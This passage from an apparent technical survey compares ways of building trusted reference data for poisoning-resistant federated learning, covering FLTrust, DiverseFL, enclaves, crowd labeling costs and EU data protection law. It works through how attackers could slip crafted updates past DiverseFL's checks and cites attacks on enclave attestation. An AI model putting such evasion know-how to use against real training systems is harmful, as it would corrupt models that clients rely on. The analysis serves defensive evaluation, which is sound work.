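FLTrust was much better than plain averaging, but it misclassified more than a third of the images in every test. Yang and colleagues suggest that its accuracy suffers when the root dataset differs from the clients' data. They may be right, but the experiment cannot confirm it because they report FLTrust's error only under attack, do not give the size of its root dataset, and tried more uneven data (settings of 0.3 and 0.1) only with FedIDM, which became less accurate.

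FedIDM needs no volunteers. Each client sends the server a small synthetic dataset that condenses its own data. The server corrects suspicious labels and computes a reference update from the corrected data. It then groups clients' updates by score and randomly keeps one from each group.

That last step could help a minority. In the two-group example with a proportionate reference, one update from each group would remain, and the minority's share of the weight would rise from 3% to 22%. But a poisoned update with an unusual score would also form its own group. FedIDM also blends every update with recent changes to the shared model before scoring it, and those changes mostly reflect the majority. Yang and colleagues measured error over all test images together, so the net effect on minority clients is unclear.

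Li and colleagues' census experiment looked at groups separately, and FLTrust's wide gap between men and women suggests that overall accuracy can hide harm to one group. But the gap measures harm to people in the test data, not how often FLTrust turned away honest clients.

### Recruiting by quota

An operator can keep recruiting until each group has supplied a set number of examples. To do this, it has to know which groups matter and ask every volunteer which ones they belong to. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection in which Meta paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands. The speakers reported their age, gender, ethnicity and location, and whether they considered themselves native English speakers, so researchers can compare error rates across these groups.

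The quotas have to apply to the people who give data. Wedel and Ohme recruited their panel to match German internet users in age, gender and education, then added more young adults, but 87% of the people they asked gave nothing in the first round. Some quotas also take more invitations to fill. At UK Biobank's rates, recruiting 50 volunteers from the most deprived areas would take about 1,600 invitations, compared with 600 in the least deprived.

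Equal quotas suit FLTrust because it uses its reference only to set the scores. In the example, a root dataset split equally between the two groups gives every honest client the same score, so the combined update keeps the true proportions of 90 to 10. In a method such as BR-DRAG, which mixes the reference into the model, the same quotas would pull the model toward the minority.

The benefit of equal quotas shrinks as the number of groups grows. With ten groups whose updates all lie 80° from one another, every honest client scores 0.51, barely above the poisoned update's 0.5. Quotas also don't correct for selection within each group. For example, the 3.1% of people in the most deprived areas who joined UK Biobank may have been healthier than their neighbors.

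### Weighting the people who came

Weighting corrects a sample after collection. Each example's weight is its group's share of the clients divided by that group's share of the sample. If a minority makes up 10% of clients but only 2% of a panel of 300, the six minority members each get a weight of 5, and the other 294 members each get a weight of about 0.92. The operator needs to know which group each panel member belongs to and each group's share of the clients.

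Van Alten and colleagues could do this for UK Biobank because the census had asked many of the same questions. They estimated each participant's probability of volunteering from age, sex, ethnicity, education, work, region, housing, car ownership, health and whether they lived alone, then gave more weight to people who were less likely to volunteer. The weighting raised the share of participants in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the 9.3% in the eligible population. On average, it also removed 87% of the bias in a set of relationships between pairs of characteristics.

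When they left both characteristics in a pair out of the calculation, the weights removed only 69%. This figure is the better guide to traits that no census records, such as how people type. The weights also cut the effective sample size to 32% of the original. UK Biobank is large enough to withstand this, but a panel of 300 would be left with the equivalent of 96 people. An app developer would also need a substitute for the census, since a national census does not describe the users of one keyboard.

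Even perfect weights only reproduce a proportionate sample, in which the minority scores 0.28. To raise that score to 0.77, the server would have to weight the six minority members to make up half of the reference. The effective sample size would then fall from 300 to 24, and a single attacker among the six would control a twelfth of the reference.

Weighting also cannot restore people who are absent, because it only multiplies the examples the server has. UK Biobank recorded 236 participants of Bangladeshi origin, or 0.05%, compared with 0.33% in the 2011 census. If an operator drew 300 participants at random, there would be an 87% chance that none were of Bangladeshi origin. For 300 people drawn at random from the same age range in the census, the chance would be 37%.

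The operator could give the missing group's weight to people who seem similar, but would have no data to check whether they are. Weighting requires a milder version of the same assumption for everyone else, that volunteers resemble non-volunteers with the same recorded characteristics.

### A reference update for each group

The server could instead compute one reference per group and score each client against the reference for its group. In the example, every honest client would then score 1, apart from sampling noise. But the server would have to know which group each client belongs to, and a malicious client could lie about that.

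The server could avoid the question by comparing each client with every reference and keeping the best score, but this would let more poisoned updates through. For example, a poisoned update might lie 60° beyond the minority's direction, and so 140° from the majority's. A single proportionate reference would exclude it, but it scores 0.5 against the minority's reference, even though it pushes the model largely against the majority's data. The server could limit the damage by capping each group's total weight at its share of the clients, but it would then need to know those shares as well.

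Separate references also divide the sample. If the noise-to-signal ratio of one example is again 400, and 30 of the panel's 300 examples come from the minority, the expected cosine similarity between a group's reference and its true direction would be 0.26 for the minority and 0.63 for the majority. Honest minority clients would still score less than half as much as majority clients, so the operator would need equal quotas here too.

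Rassou and Gonzalez's FoggyTrust takes a related approach by scoring groups of similar clients on separate servers. DiverseFL, another defense, goes as far as possible in this direction by keeping a sample from every client.

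## Employees and hired contributors: a sample from people the server can vet

Quotas and weights can correct for who volunteers, but only if the volunteers are honest. If 20% of a server's clients are malicious and the server picks 300 clients at random for its panel, about 60 of them will be attackers. The server needs a root dataset because it cannot tell which clients to trust, so a dataset built from those same clients has the same problem.

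If each attacker supplies an example that pushes the model as hard as an honest example does, but in the opposite direction, the 60 bad examples cancel 60 good ones. The reference update then has 60% of its proper signal and as much noise as before. The cosine formula depends on squared lengths, so the panel is equivalent to 0.6² × 300, or 108, clean examples.

The server could tolerate that, but attackers have more reason to volunteer than most people. If they are four times as likely to join, they make up half the panel and the signal disappears. In the Dutch survey panel, 12% of people sent usable data. If honest clients respond at that rate and every malicious client responds, attackers supply two-thirds of the sample. The reference update then points backward, and FLTrust favors poisoned updates.

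A panel open to all clients therefore needs an honest majority, just as the outlier rules do. Employees and hired contributors avoid this requirement because the server chooses them for reasons unrelated to their updates. Cao and colleagues suggest employees as a source of root data for FLTrust.

### What vetting and checking can catch

Checking identities stops one person from joining under many names, but it does not reveal a hired person's intentions. The operator therefore also has to decide how much of the sample each contributor may provide.

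Suppose each hired person has a 1% chance of being malicious. With ten contributors, the chance of at least one attacker is 10%, and each attacker would supply 30 of the 300 examples. With a hundred contributors, the chance rises to 63%, but each attacker would supply only three examples. A hundred contributors are therefore safer for a method that averages over the whole sample, but ten are safer if one bad example can break the method.

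In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put bad examples into the clean sets of five defenses, none of which scores clients' updates. With 100 clean images, one detector caught 99.95% of poisoned training images, but it caught only 3.11% after a single poisoned image entered the clean set. MW-Net, which uses its clean set to decide how much weight each training example gets, held up much better. When 20 of its 100 examples were mislabeled, the resulting model's accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. FLTrust also averages over its examples, so it probably behaves more like MW-Net, at least if each bad example affects the average no more than a good one does.

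Independent relabeling catches many wrong labels, but not all. In the same study, people spotted most of the images with altered labels. But when the attacker changed the image slightly and left the label correct, people picked out clean images about as well as random selection would. Reviewing text has the same problem. If a contributor types "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious", every next-word label is correct, so a reviewer has no obvious reason to reject the sentence.

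The server can also check each contributor against the others by computing the reference without that person's examples and seeing whether those examples push the model in the opposite direction. This would flag someone who supplies reversed examples, but it would also flag the only honest speaker of a dialect. Zeng and colleagues automate a related idea by splitting a dataset so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. Their method selected poison-free subsets under a wide range of attacks, but because it looks for data that differs from the rest, it may also discard unusual honest examples. The operator can at least ask a hired contributor about such examples.

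### Thirty people with a phone at the waist

HAR, the activity dataset in the FLTrust experiments, is an example of what close supervision produces. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2013), in *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, recruited 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48. Each wore a Samsung Galaxy S II at the waist in a laboratory and followed a script:

- stand, sit and lie down, twice each, for 15 seconds at a time
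- walk on level ground twice, for 15 seconds at a time
- walk down and up stairs three times each, for 12 seconds at a time

The activities took 192 seconds, with five-second rests in between. Everyone followed the script twice, first with the phone fixed to the left side of the belt and then with it wherever they preferred.

The phone measured acceleration and rotation 50 times a second. The researchers cut the recordings into 2.56-second windows, long enough for a full walking cycle of two steps. Each window overlaps the next by half. The dataset's official page, by Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues, lists 10,299 examples, or about 343 per person.

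One volunteer could thus supply a 300-example root dataset in under seven minutes of activity, but it would be a poor one because the windows overlap and all come from one person.

The setup made poisoning difficult. The researchers told each person what to do and watched them do it, and *Human Behavior Recognition Model Based on Feature and Classifier Selection* reports that the labels were marked by hand with the help of video. A standard classifier got 96% of the test examples right. Its main mistake was classifying 57 of 491 sitting examples as standing, which Anguita and colleagues attribute to the phone's position on the body.

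The same supervision makes the data unlike what clients' phones would hold. Nobody in the sample is over 48, carries the phone in a handbag, or stops halfway up the stairs to answer it. Garcia-Gonzalez, Rivero and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Public Domain Dataset for Real-Life Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphone Sensors* that results from HAR could not be trusted for people using their phones in their own way.

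### Scripted and everyday recordings

The phone's position alone makes a large difference to the recordings. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) measured how easily a simple classifier can tell two sets of recordings apart, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1, using datasets that included HAR. Recordings from different collections with the phone in roughly the same place scored 0.78 on average. Recordings of the same people in the same study, with the phone on different parts of the body, scored 0.91.

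Albert, Azeze and colleagues (2017) compared supervised and unsupervised recordings directly in *In-lab versus at-home activity recognition in ambulatory subjects*. They gave 13 people with spinal cord injuries a waist sensor and asked them to perform similar activities in a clinic and at home. A model trained on the clinic recordings was 91.6% accurate when tested on clinic recordings but 54.6% accurate on home recordings, although the people were the same and were still following instructions.

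The table compares that result with studies of everyday activity in preschool children and in older adults. The figures for children come from *Machine Learning Models for Classifying Physical Activity in Free-Living Preschool Children*. The figures for older adults come from *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (2026), in which Khayami, Hwang and colleagues trained several models on scripted recordings of students. The first row gives accuracy, and the others give F-scores, which reflect both missed activities and false detections.

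| People tested, and sensor | Model trained on laboratory data | Model trained on data from the tested setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with spinal cord injuries at home, waist | 54.6% | 85.9% |
| Preschool children, hip | 64.4% | 85.9% |
| Preschool children, wrist | 60.2% | 80.6% |
| Older adults, wrist | 38.4–60.5% | 34.4–57.1% |

Everyday training data helped a lot in the first three rows and apparently not at all in the last. One reason may be that Albert and colleagues tested their model on people whose other recordings were in the training data, while Khayami and colleagues excluded the tested person from training. Part of the benefit of home recordings may therefore come from training on the tested person's own movements. Sitting and standing also made up 87% of the older adults' data. The student data had no examples of lying down, so the two figures in the last row cover different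 sets of activities.

None of these studies used the recordings to score clients, and a reference update can be useful even when it would train a bad model. But more data of the same kind would not reduce the error in a scripted sample or the skew in Gboard's server logs.

An operator can vet people without scripting what they do. Employees could carry their own phones for a week and label their activities as they go. Garcia-Gonzalez and colleagues collected data this way from 19 people, who chose an activity in an app before starting it. The labels are the weak point. *A Matter of Annotation* (2023) reports that participants often forgot to enter them, and *Semantically Encoding Activity Labels for Context-Aware Human Activity Recognition* (2025) warns that people who label their activities afterward may misremember them. For a root dataset, the operator could collect far more than 300 examples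 and keep only those whose labels it has some reason to trust.

### Paying for labels and paying for data

Hired labelers vouch only for the labels. If the examples come from clients, an attacker may have written some of them. The operator can also control the examples by hiring people to produce the data, but people may behave differently than usual when they know they are producing data for pay.

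Outsiders can label an example only if it contains the answer. They can read a handwritten digit, name the animal in a photograph or transcribe a clear recording, but they cannot tell what a keyboard user meant to type. Someone who enters "see you at the bat" may have meant "bar" or "bay", or may have typed the intended word. An outsider would choose the most likely word, which is roughly what the keyboard's model already does. The typist has to supply the answer, either by correcting the word or by copying a prompt.

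Motion data has the same problem. Geissler, Nshimyimana and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Confusion* that researchers can hardly check these signals by eye and have to trust the supplied labels. Albert and colleagues did label their recordings from the signals, but they knew the order in which each person had performed the activities.

Outsiders make mistakes even on data they can label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The last column applies their error rates to a sample of 300.

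| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels | Expected in 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | fewer than 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% | 2 |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% | 4 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% | 9 |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 5.83% | 17 |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% | 30 |

The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the workers never saw the examples that the software didn't flag. Much of the evidence for root datasets comes from experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have the lowest error rates of the ten, so an operator should expect more errors than those experiments contained.

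Honest mistakes do limited harm. If a wrong label reverses an example's effect, 300 examples with an error rate of 3.3% are as useful as about 262 correct ones, and with a rate of 10% they are as useful as 192. Many of the "errors" are just hard cases. For 552 of the 725 film reviews with rejected labels, the five workers reached no majority. An operator that needs only 300 examples can drop such cases, but its sample will then contain too few ambiguous reviews.

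Three labels per example remove most careless mistakes if the labelers work independently. If each labeler is wrong 5% of the time and they all tend to pick the same wrong answer, a majority of three is wrong 0.7% of the time, which is about two examples in 300 instead of 15. If two of the three copy their answers from the same source, they always outvote the third, and the error rate matches that of the source.

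### Crowd workers who use language models

A language model is now the obvious common source. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey on two crowd-work platforms in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk for using a language model. Both groups had approval ratings above 98%, so a good rating on a platform is weak vetting. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have worked together or been the same person.

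The flags are informed guesses, since nobody knows for certain who used a model. The survey also asked for opinions in free text, and people who only click on a label may behave differently. But the gap between the platforms is too large for these limitations to explain.

Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use AI, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask, but the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

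Researchers who rely on crowd work report the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 of them. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of language model use in it. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones.

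How much workers' use of AI matters depends on what the operator is buying. A current model may label a photograph more accurately than a tired worker does, and the main loss is that three labels for the same photograph may not be independent. If the operator is paying for samples of how people write, generated text defeats the purpose. Xu and Malkin found that the suspected AI answers were longer than the others and more alike, so a sample full of them would not represent how users write or how much their writing varies.

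Employees are easier to supervise. A keyboard company can have them type on a test version of its own keyboard that logs every keystroke. Pasted text would be obvious in the log, though someone could still retype a model's answer by hand.

### What 300 examples cost

Labeling is cheap. Collecting three labels for each of 300 examples, at 30 seconds per label, takes 7.5 hours and costs $112.50 at the $15 an hour Xu and Malkin paid. Some operators pay much less. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) describes a series of labeling tasks that attracted 504 crowd workers in six and a half hours for $424.68, or 84 cents each. A third of the project's contributors lived in Venezuela. Such workers may label well, but their own typing would not represent that of English keyboard users.

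Most of the other work depends on the number of people. The next table gives hours of work for a sample of 300 examples from 30, 100 or 300 hired contributors. It assumes that each contributor spends five minutes producing data and that 78% of those who start pass the checks, as in the labeling project. It also assumes ten minutes of staff time to recruit and screen each person who starts, and ten more to explain the terms to each contributor, record consent and handle later requests. Both staff times are guesses.

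| Item | 30 people | 100 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Producing the data | 2.5 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| Recruitment and screening | 6.4 | 21.4 | 64.1 |
| Consent | 5.0 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| Total hours | 21.4 | 53.9 | 146.6 |
| Cost at $15 an hour | $320 | $810 | $2,200 |
| Effective sample size (correlation 0.1) | 158 | 250 | 300 |

With 30 people, labeling is the largest item. With 100, recruitment and consent take 71% of the hours and labeling takes 14%. For a panel of 100, labeling would take more time than recruitment and consent combined only if each of those took less than two minutes per person. Staff usually cost more than $15 an hour, so labeling's share of the total cost is even smaller. The table leaves out fixed costs such as software and legal advice.

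Expanding the panel from 30 people to 100 adds 92 effective examples for about $490, while expanding it from 100 to 300 adds only 50 more for about $1,390. A panel of around 100 therefore seems a reasonable compromise, unless the operator needs more people to cover small groups.

If the operator replaces its sample every 18 months, the limit Google sets for donated speech, it pays for two collections in three years, or about $1,620 for a panel of 100. It can save on recruitment by asking the same people again, but the sample then keeps whatever peculiarities those people have.

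Using employees removes most of the recruitment cost, since the company has already hired and screened them. But they may find it hard to refuse their employer, which can make their consent invalid under European law.

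## DiverseFL: a small sample from every client, held in an enclave

DiverseFL asks every client for a small sample of its own data and judges that client's updates only against that sample, so volunteers, employees and hired contributors don't have to represent clients who supplied nothing. Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues designed it for clients whose data differs widely (*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Distribution*, 2020). The samples go into an enclave, so the server's operator should not be able to read them.

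### One round with two hospitals

Before training starts, each client draws a random sample of its data, usually 1% to 3%, and sends it to the enclave in encrypted form. A random draw should roughly reproduce the client's own mix of labels. The client does this only once. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The selected clients train the current model on their own data and return their updates gᵢ.
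2. Meanwhile, the enclave trains the same model on each client's sample, which gives a separate reference update rᵢ for each client.
3. The enclave accepts gᵢ only if gᵢ · rᵢ > 0 and 0.5 < ‖gᵢ‖ / ‖rᵢ‖ < 2.
4. It averages the accepted updates and applies the result to the shared model.

An update passes the first test if it lies less than 90° from the reference, and the second if it is more than half and less than twice as long as the reference. Both tests and the averaging take place inside the enclave, so the server can score clients without showing the operator any individual update.

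Suppose a children's hospital and a hospice train a model with two parameters. Their patients differ so much that their data pushes the first parameter in opposite directions.

| Client | Reference update | Update sent | Dot product | Length ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital | (2, 1) | (2.2, 0.6) | 5.0 | 1.02 | accepted |
| Hospice | (−1, 2) | (−1.5, 1.8) | 5.1 | 1.05 | accepted |
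| Children's hospital, update magnified tenfold | (2, 1) | (22, 6) | 50 | 10.2 | rejected |
| Hospice, signs reversed by a software fault | (−1, 2) | (1.5, −1.8) | −5.1 | 1.05 | rejected |

If both hospitals work correctly, the combined update is the average of the first two rows, (0.35, 1.2).

If FLTrust's root dataset came from patients like those of the children's hospital, its only reference here would be (2, 1). The hospice's correct update would then have a cosine similarity of −0.23 and get no weight, while its faulty update would have a similarity of +0.23 and enter the average.

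### Why a few examples per client can be enough

A server that checks every update against one shared sample can misjudge minorities, because their updates differ from the average. DiverseFL checks each client's update only against a sample of that client's own data, so the server doesn't need one sample that represents everyone.

A separate reference for each client also helps late in training, when honest clients' updates cancel out and a shared reference is mostly noise. The hospitals might then send updates of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but each hospital's own reference would still have a clear direction.

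The sample is also part of the data the client trains on, so the two updates share some of their noise. If a client trains on all N of its examples in one step and has shared n of them, the expected cosine similarity is at least about √(n/N), even when the examples have no common direction. This minimum is 0.10 for a 1% sample and 0.17 for a 3% sample. At those values, with the random error of 0.05 assumed earlier, an honest client would fail the direction test about once in 44 rounds with a 1% sample and less than once in 3,000 with a 3% sample. The minimum is lower if the client trains on only part of its data in each round. For a 1% sample, it falls to about 0.03 if the client trains on a random tenth.

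### The experiments

Prakash and colleagues tested DiverseFL with 23 clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The faulty clients reversed their updates, trained on flipped labels, or sent random noise or a constant value. They compared DiverseFL with an "oracle" server that knew which clients were faulty and averaged the updates from the others. The table gives final accuracy when clients shared 3% of their data. DiverseFL's results are shown as ranges over the four faults.

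| Dataset | Oracle, 5 faulty | DiverseFL, 5 faulty | Oracle, 17 faulty | DiverseFL, 17 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6% | 94.6–94.7% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 80.6–80.8% | 28.5% | 28.4–28.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.3% | 41.5–42.4% | 18.1% | 18.0–18.1% |

DiverseFL did about as well as the oracle even when three-quarters of the clients were faulty. The models in those tests were still useless, presumably because the six remaining clients held only a few of the classes, and a filter can't recover data that only the faulty clients have.

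In an earlier experiment with 20 MNIST clients, the direction test rarely missed a fault. One client was faulty in 254 of 1,000 rounds, and its update passed in one of those 254. Another was faulty in 234 rounds, and its update passed in two of those. Updates from working clients always passed.

A 1% sample did as well as a 3% sample on MNIST and almost as well on CIFAR-10, but the larger sample was noticeably better on CIFAR-100. If the 23 clients held equal amounts of data, 1% of a client's CIFAR-100 images would be about 22. In total, the enclave held 500 to 1,800 images from all clients, compared with FLTrust's usual 100.

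DiverseFL's largest gain in accuracy over earlier defenses is about 16 percentage points in one version of the paper and about 39 in another. FLTrust was the most accurate of the earlier methods, but it fell well short of DiverseFL, especially on the two harder datasets. Prakash and colleagues attribute this gap to the difference between FLTrust's root dataset and each client's data.

The experiments also included a backdoor that makes the model label the digit 3 as 4, or a frog as a ship. DiverseFL blocked the backdoor, but FLTrust did not. However, the attackers multiplied their updates by five, and DiverseFL rejects any update more than twice as long as its reference. The length test may have caught every malicious update, so the experiment does not show whether DiverseFL would stop a backdoor sent at normal length.

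### A sample that matches the attack

DiverseFL works best with clients that are honest when they enroll and malfunction later. Prakash and colleagues give the example of cancer research limited to accredited hospitals. A hospital can be expected to send a clean sample when it enrolls, and a later software fault or break-in would not alter that sample.

A client that is malicious from the start can submit a sample with the same false labels it will train on. The reference then points in the same direction as the poisoned update, so the update passes both tests.

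Prakash and colleagues propose screening the samples first. The server trains a model on its own clean dataset and runs it on each client's sample inside the enclave. A company's employees could collect and label this dataset. If the model's predictions match too few of a client's labels, the server excludes that client. In their test, 8 of 23 clients flipped their labels, and a clean dataset of 2% of the training data was enough to find all eight. Without the screening, DiverseFL lost considerable accuracy.

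The screening brings back the problem that per-client samples were meant to solve. Two percent of the training set is 1,200 images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, at least ten times the size of FLTrust's root dataset. An honest client may also fail the screening if its data differs from what the employees' model was trained on. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a person could check doubtful samples, but clients sent those samples on the understanding that nobody would read them.

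The screening also has to be lenient. On CIFAR-10, the server accepted any client whose labels matched the model's predictions at least 30% of the time. In the Grad-BANT experiments, a model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images was right 54% of the time. If the screening model had the same accuracy, an attacker could mislabel about 45% of its sample and still expect to pass.

An attacker with a clean sample can still do damage, because it knows the sample and can calculate its reference update exactly. Suppose every client's reference is (2, 0), honest clients send (2, 0), and attackers send (0.07, 3.99). The malicious update is 89° from the reference and just under twice as long, so DiverseFL accepts it and gives it the same weight as any other. Five such attackers among 23 clients turn the combined update by 29°, and 17 turn it by 79°. FLTrust, with the same reference, would give these updates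 so little weight that 17 attackers would turn the result by only 3°.

The experiments did not include faults that exploit this. The server could require an angle smaller than 90°, but with samples this small, honest updates may have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 or 0.2, so it would first need more data from clients.

### Enrolling hospitals and enrolling phones

Enrollment is manageable for a group of 20 hospitals, since each can sign an agreement and have its staff prepare the sample. A hospital with 20,000 scans would contribute 200 to 600. The sample becomes outdated when, for example, the hospital buys a new scanner. Its honest updates might then fail the tests, and the hospital would have to send a new sample. Every replacement gives an intruder another chance to submit a poisoned sample.

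DiverseFL would be harder to use with phones. In Google's 2018 Gboard study, 1.5 million phones each trained on about 400 sentences. If each phone shared 1% to 3% of its sentences, or 4 to 12, the enclaves would hold 6 to 18 million sentences. The enclaves would also have to identify each returning phone, and every new phone would have to send a sample before taking part.

Consent is a bigger obstacle, because every client has to agree to share a sample. If phone owners agreed as rarely as the Dutch panel members who donated activity data, 88% of phones would have no reference update. The server could exclude those phones, but then the volunteers' peculiarities would shape the whole model and not just the scoring. Accepting their updates unchecked would let attackers avoid the check by declining to share a sample.

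Computing power matters less. Prakash and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, as the client and counted how many reference updates one enclave could compute while the client trained and sent its update. The highest count was 490 clients in one version of the paper and 316 in another. With VGG-11, a larger image-recognition network, one enclave could serve 119 clients on CIFAR-100 at 1% sharing, and the lowest figure at 3% sharing was 38. At those rates, a round with 6,500 phones would need about 55 to 170 enclaves. A modern phone trains faster than a Raspberry Pi 3, which would leave each enclave less time, but newer processors give enclaves far more memory than the 128 megabytes in these tests.

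### What a client can check before sending its sample

A client has no reason to trust an enclave just because the operator says there is one. Remote attestation lets the client check:

1. The client sends the server a random number, called a challenge.
2. The processor computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the program in the enclave. It signs the hash and the challenge with a key built into the hardware.
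3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program. The challenge shows that the report is new.
4. If everything matches, the client encrypts its sample so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

The enclave can also "seal" a sample by encrypting it with a key tied to the program's identity, so that the sample can sit on an ordinary disk without a different program being able to decrypt it.

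Attestation identifies the program, but someone still has to read the published code to check whether it keeps the samples private. Attestation also does not necessarily identify the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine, and the client's check would still indicate a legitimate one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

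Attestation can also work in the other direction, with the client proving to the server that it trained correctly. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Sentinel, and tests it on Raspberry Pi devices. Protected hardware on the client records the path the training program takes and how it uses important variables, and the server discards the update if the record shows tampering. Clients don't have to share any examples, but if a client's data was false before training began, running the program correctly would still produce a poisoned update.

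### What the server's operator can still do

An enclave depends on the operator for everything that enters and leaves it. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an operator can use this control to influence training and expose clients' updates without breaking any encryption. The operator can withhold messages from certain clients, or restart the enclave from an earlier saved state and rerun the same round. In one experiment, the operator excluded the clients that had pictures of trucks, and the model became bad at recognizing trucks.

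Repeating a round without one client can reveal that client's update. If the average of 20 hospitals' updates is a, and the average without one of them is b, the missing hospital's update is 20a − 19b. An operator that sees the shared model after each run could do this calculation.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to spread the work over several servers with enclaves. The servers share a record that they can only add to, so none can return to an earlier state undetected. Before computing an average, they also compare which clients' messages each has received. The system ran on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 clients.

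The hardware has weaknesses too. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) described a cheap device that makes a server's processor read old data from memory as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers could also use it to forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the operator has, and an enclave is supposed to protect data from the operator. Two months later, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported further attacks on AMD's equivalent, one of which also made it possible to forge attestation.

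Manufacturers can fix some enclave flaws, but a fix cannot recover samples that have already leaked. DiverseFL keeps its samples until training ends, so a flaw discovered in the tenth month could expose data that clients sent in the first.

Intel is also retiring SGX, the enclave technology that Prakash and colleagues used to build DiverseFL. According to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), the Xeon 7 will be Intel's last processor with SGX. Intel is moving to TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine instead of a single program. This makes existing software easier to run, but clients usually have to trust much more code.

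### Google's enclaves and what they leave to check

Google already uses protected hardware for its keyboard, Gboard. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the general design. Sun and Sun announced in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (April 2024) that Gboard was starting to use it, at first in experiments, to find common words missing from its dictionary. An earlier method needed 500,000 users for each letter position, so it suited English and Indonesian but not languages with few users. With the new system, before uploading anything, a phone can verify that only an approved process can decrypt the data and that this process releases only aggregate results with privacy protection.

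Google has since used the system to study how people use generative AI features on their phones (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*), and now also uses it to train keyboard models. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* notes that outsiders can inspect all the server software that affects privacy, but that the privacy guarantees depend on the processors working correctly.

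DiverseFL's tests would add little to Google's training system, because the enclaves there compute the updates themselves. A malicious phone can still send false data, but DiverseFL handles that attack worst, because the sample would be false too. Per-client samples therefore make more sense for hospitals that can send a few hundred scans but not their whole archive. Whether a hospital may send even those scans depends partly on whether the law treats work inside an enclave as processing personal data.

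Google is also trying to rely less on hardware. In 2026, Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* added to the enclaves a form of secure aggregation in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. This should limit what an attacker learns by breaking into an enclave. But if the enclave can decrypt only totals, secure aggregation again prevents it from scoring individual updates.

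## European data protection law applied to a panel of 300 users

Suppose a keyboard company in the European Union wants a root dataset. It asks each of 300 users for one message they have already typed and sent, keeps the messages on a server, and uses them in every training round to score updates from other phones. Nobody has to label the messages, but an employee may read them to look for poisoned examples.

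The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, and it has no exemption for small samples. Automated storage and comparison count as processing even if no human sees the data. Keeping the messages or a hospital's scans in an enclave therefore helps secure them but does not take them outside the law.

### Consent or legitimate interests

The company needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. It can't rely on a contract with the user, because the keyboard works without the panel. That leaves consent, under Article 6(1)(a), and legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f), which would let the company use users' messages without asking them.

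National regulators issue joint guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains the three-step test for legitimate interests:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Catching poisoned updates should pass, since the EDPB's own examples include better threat detection in an information system.
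2. The company must have no less intrusive way to achieve it. It would have to explain why messages written by hired contributors or generated by a language model are not good enough. Xu and Zhang's finding that public data does not fully capture how people type on phones would help.
3. Users' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. Here the company is in trouble if it has told people that their messages stay on their phones, because the test takes account of what they reasonably expect.

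Even a company that passes the test will usually need consent under a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive. Article 5(3) requires an app to get consent before reading information stored on a phone, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Copying old messages for a root dataset does not fall under that exception.

| | Consent | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| What the company needs | A clear yes from each user | A documented three-step test |
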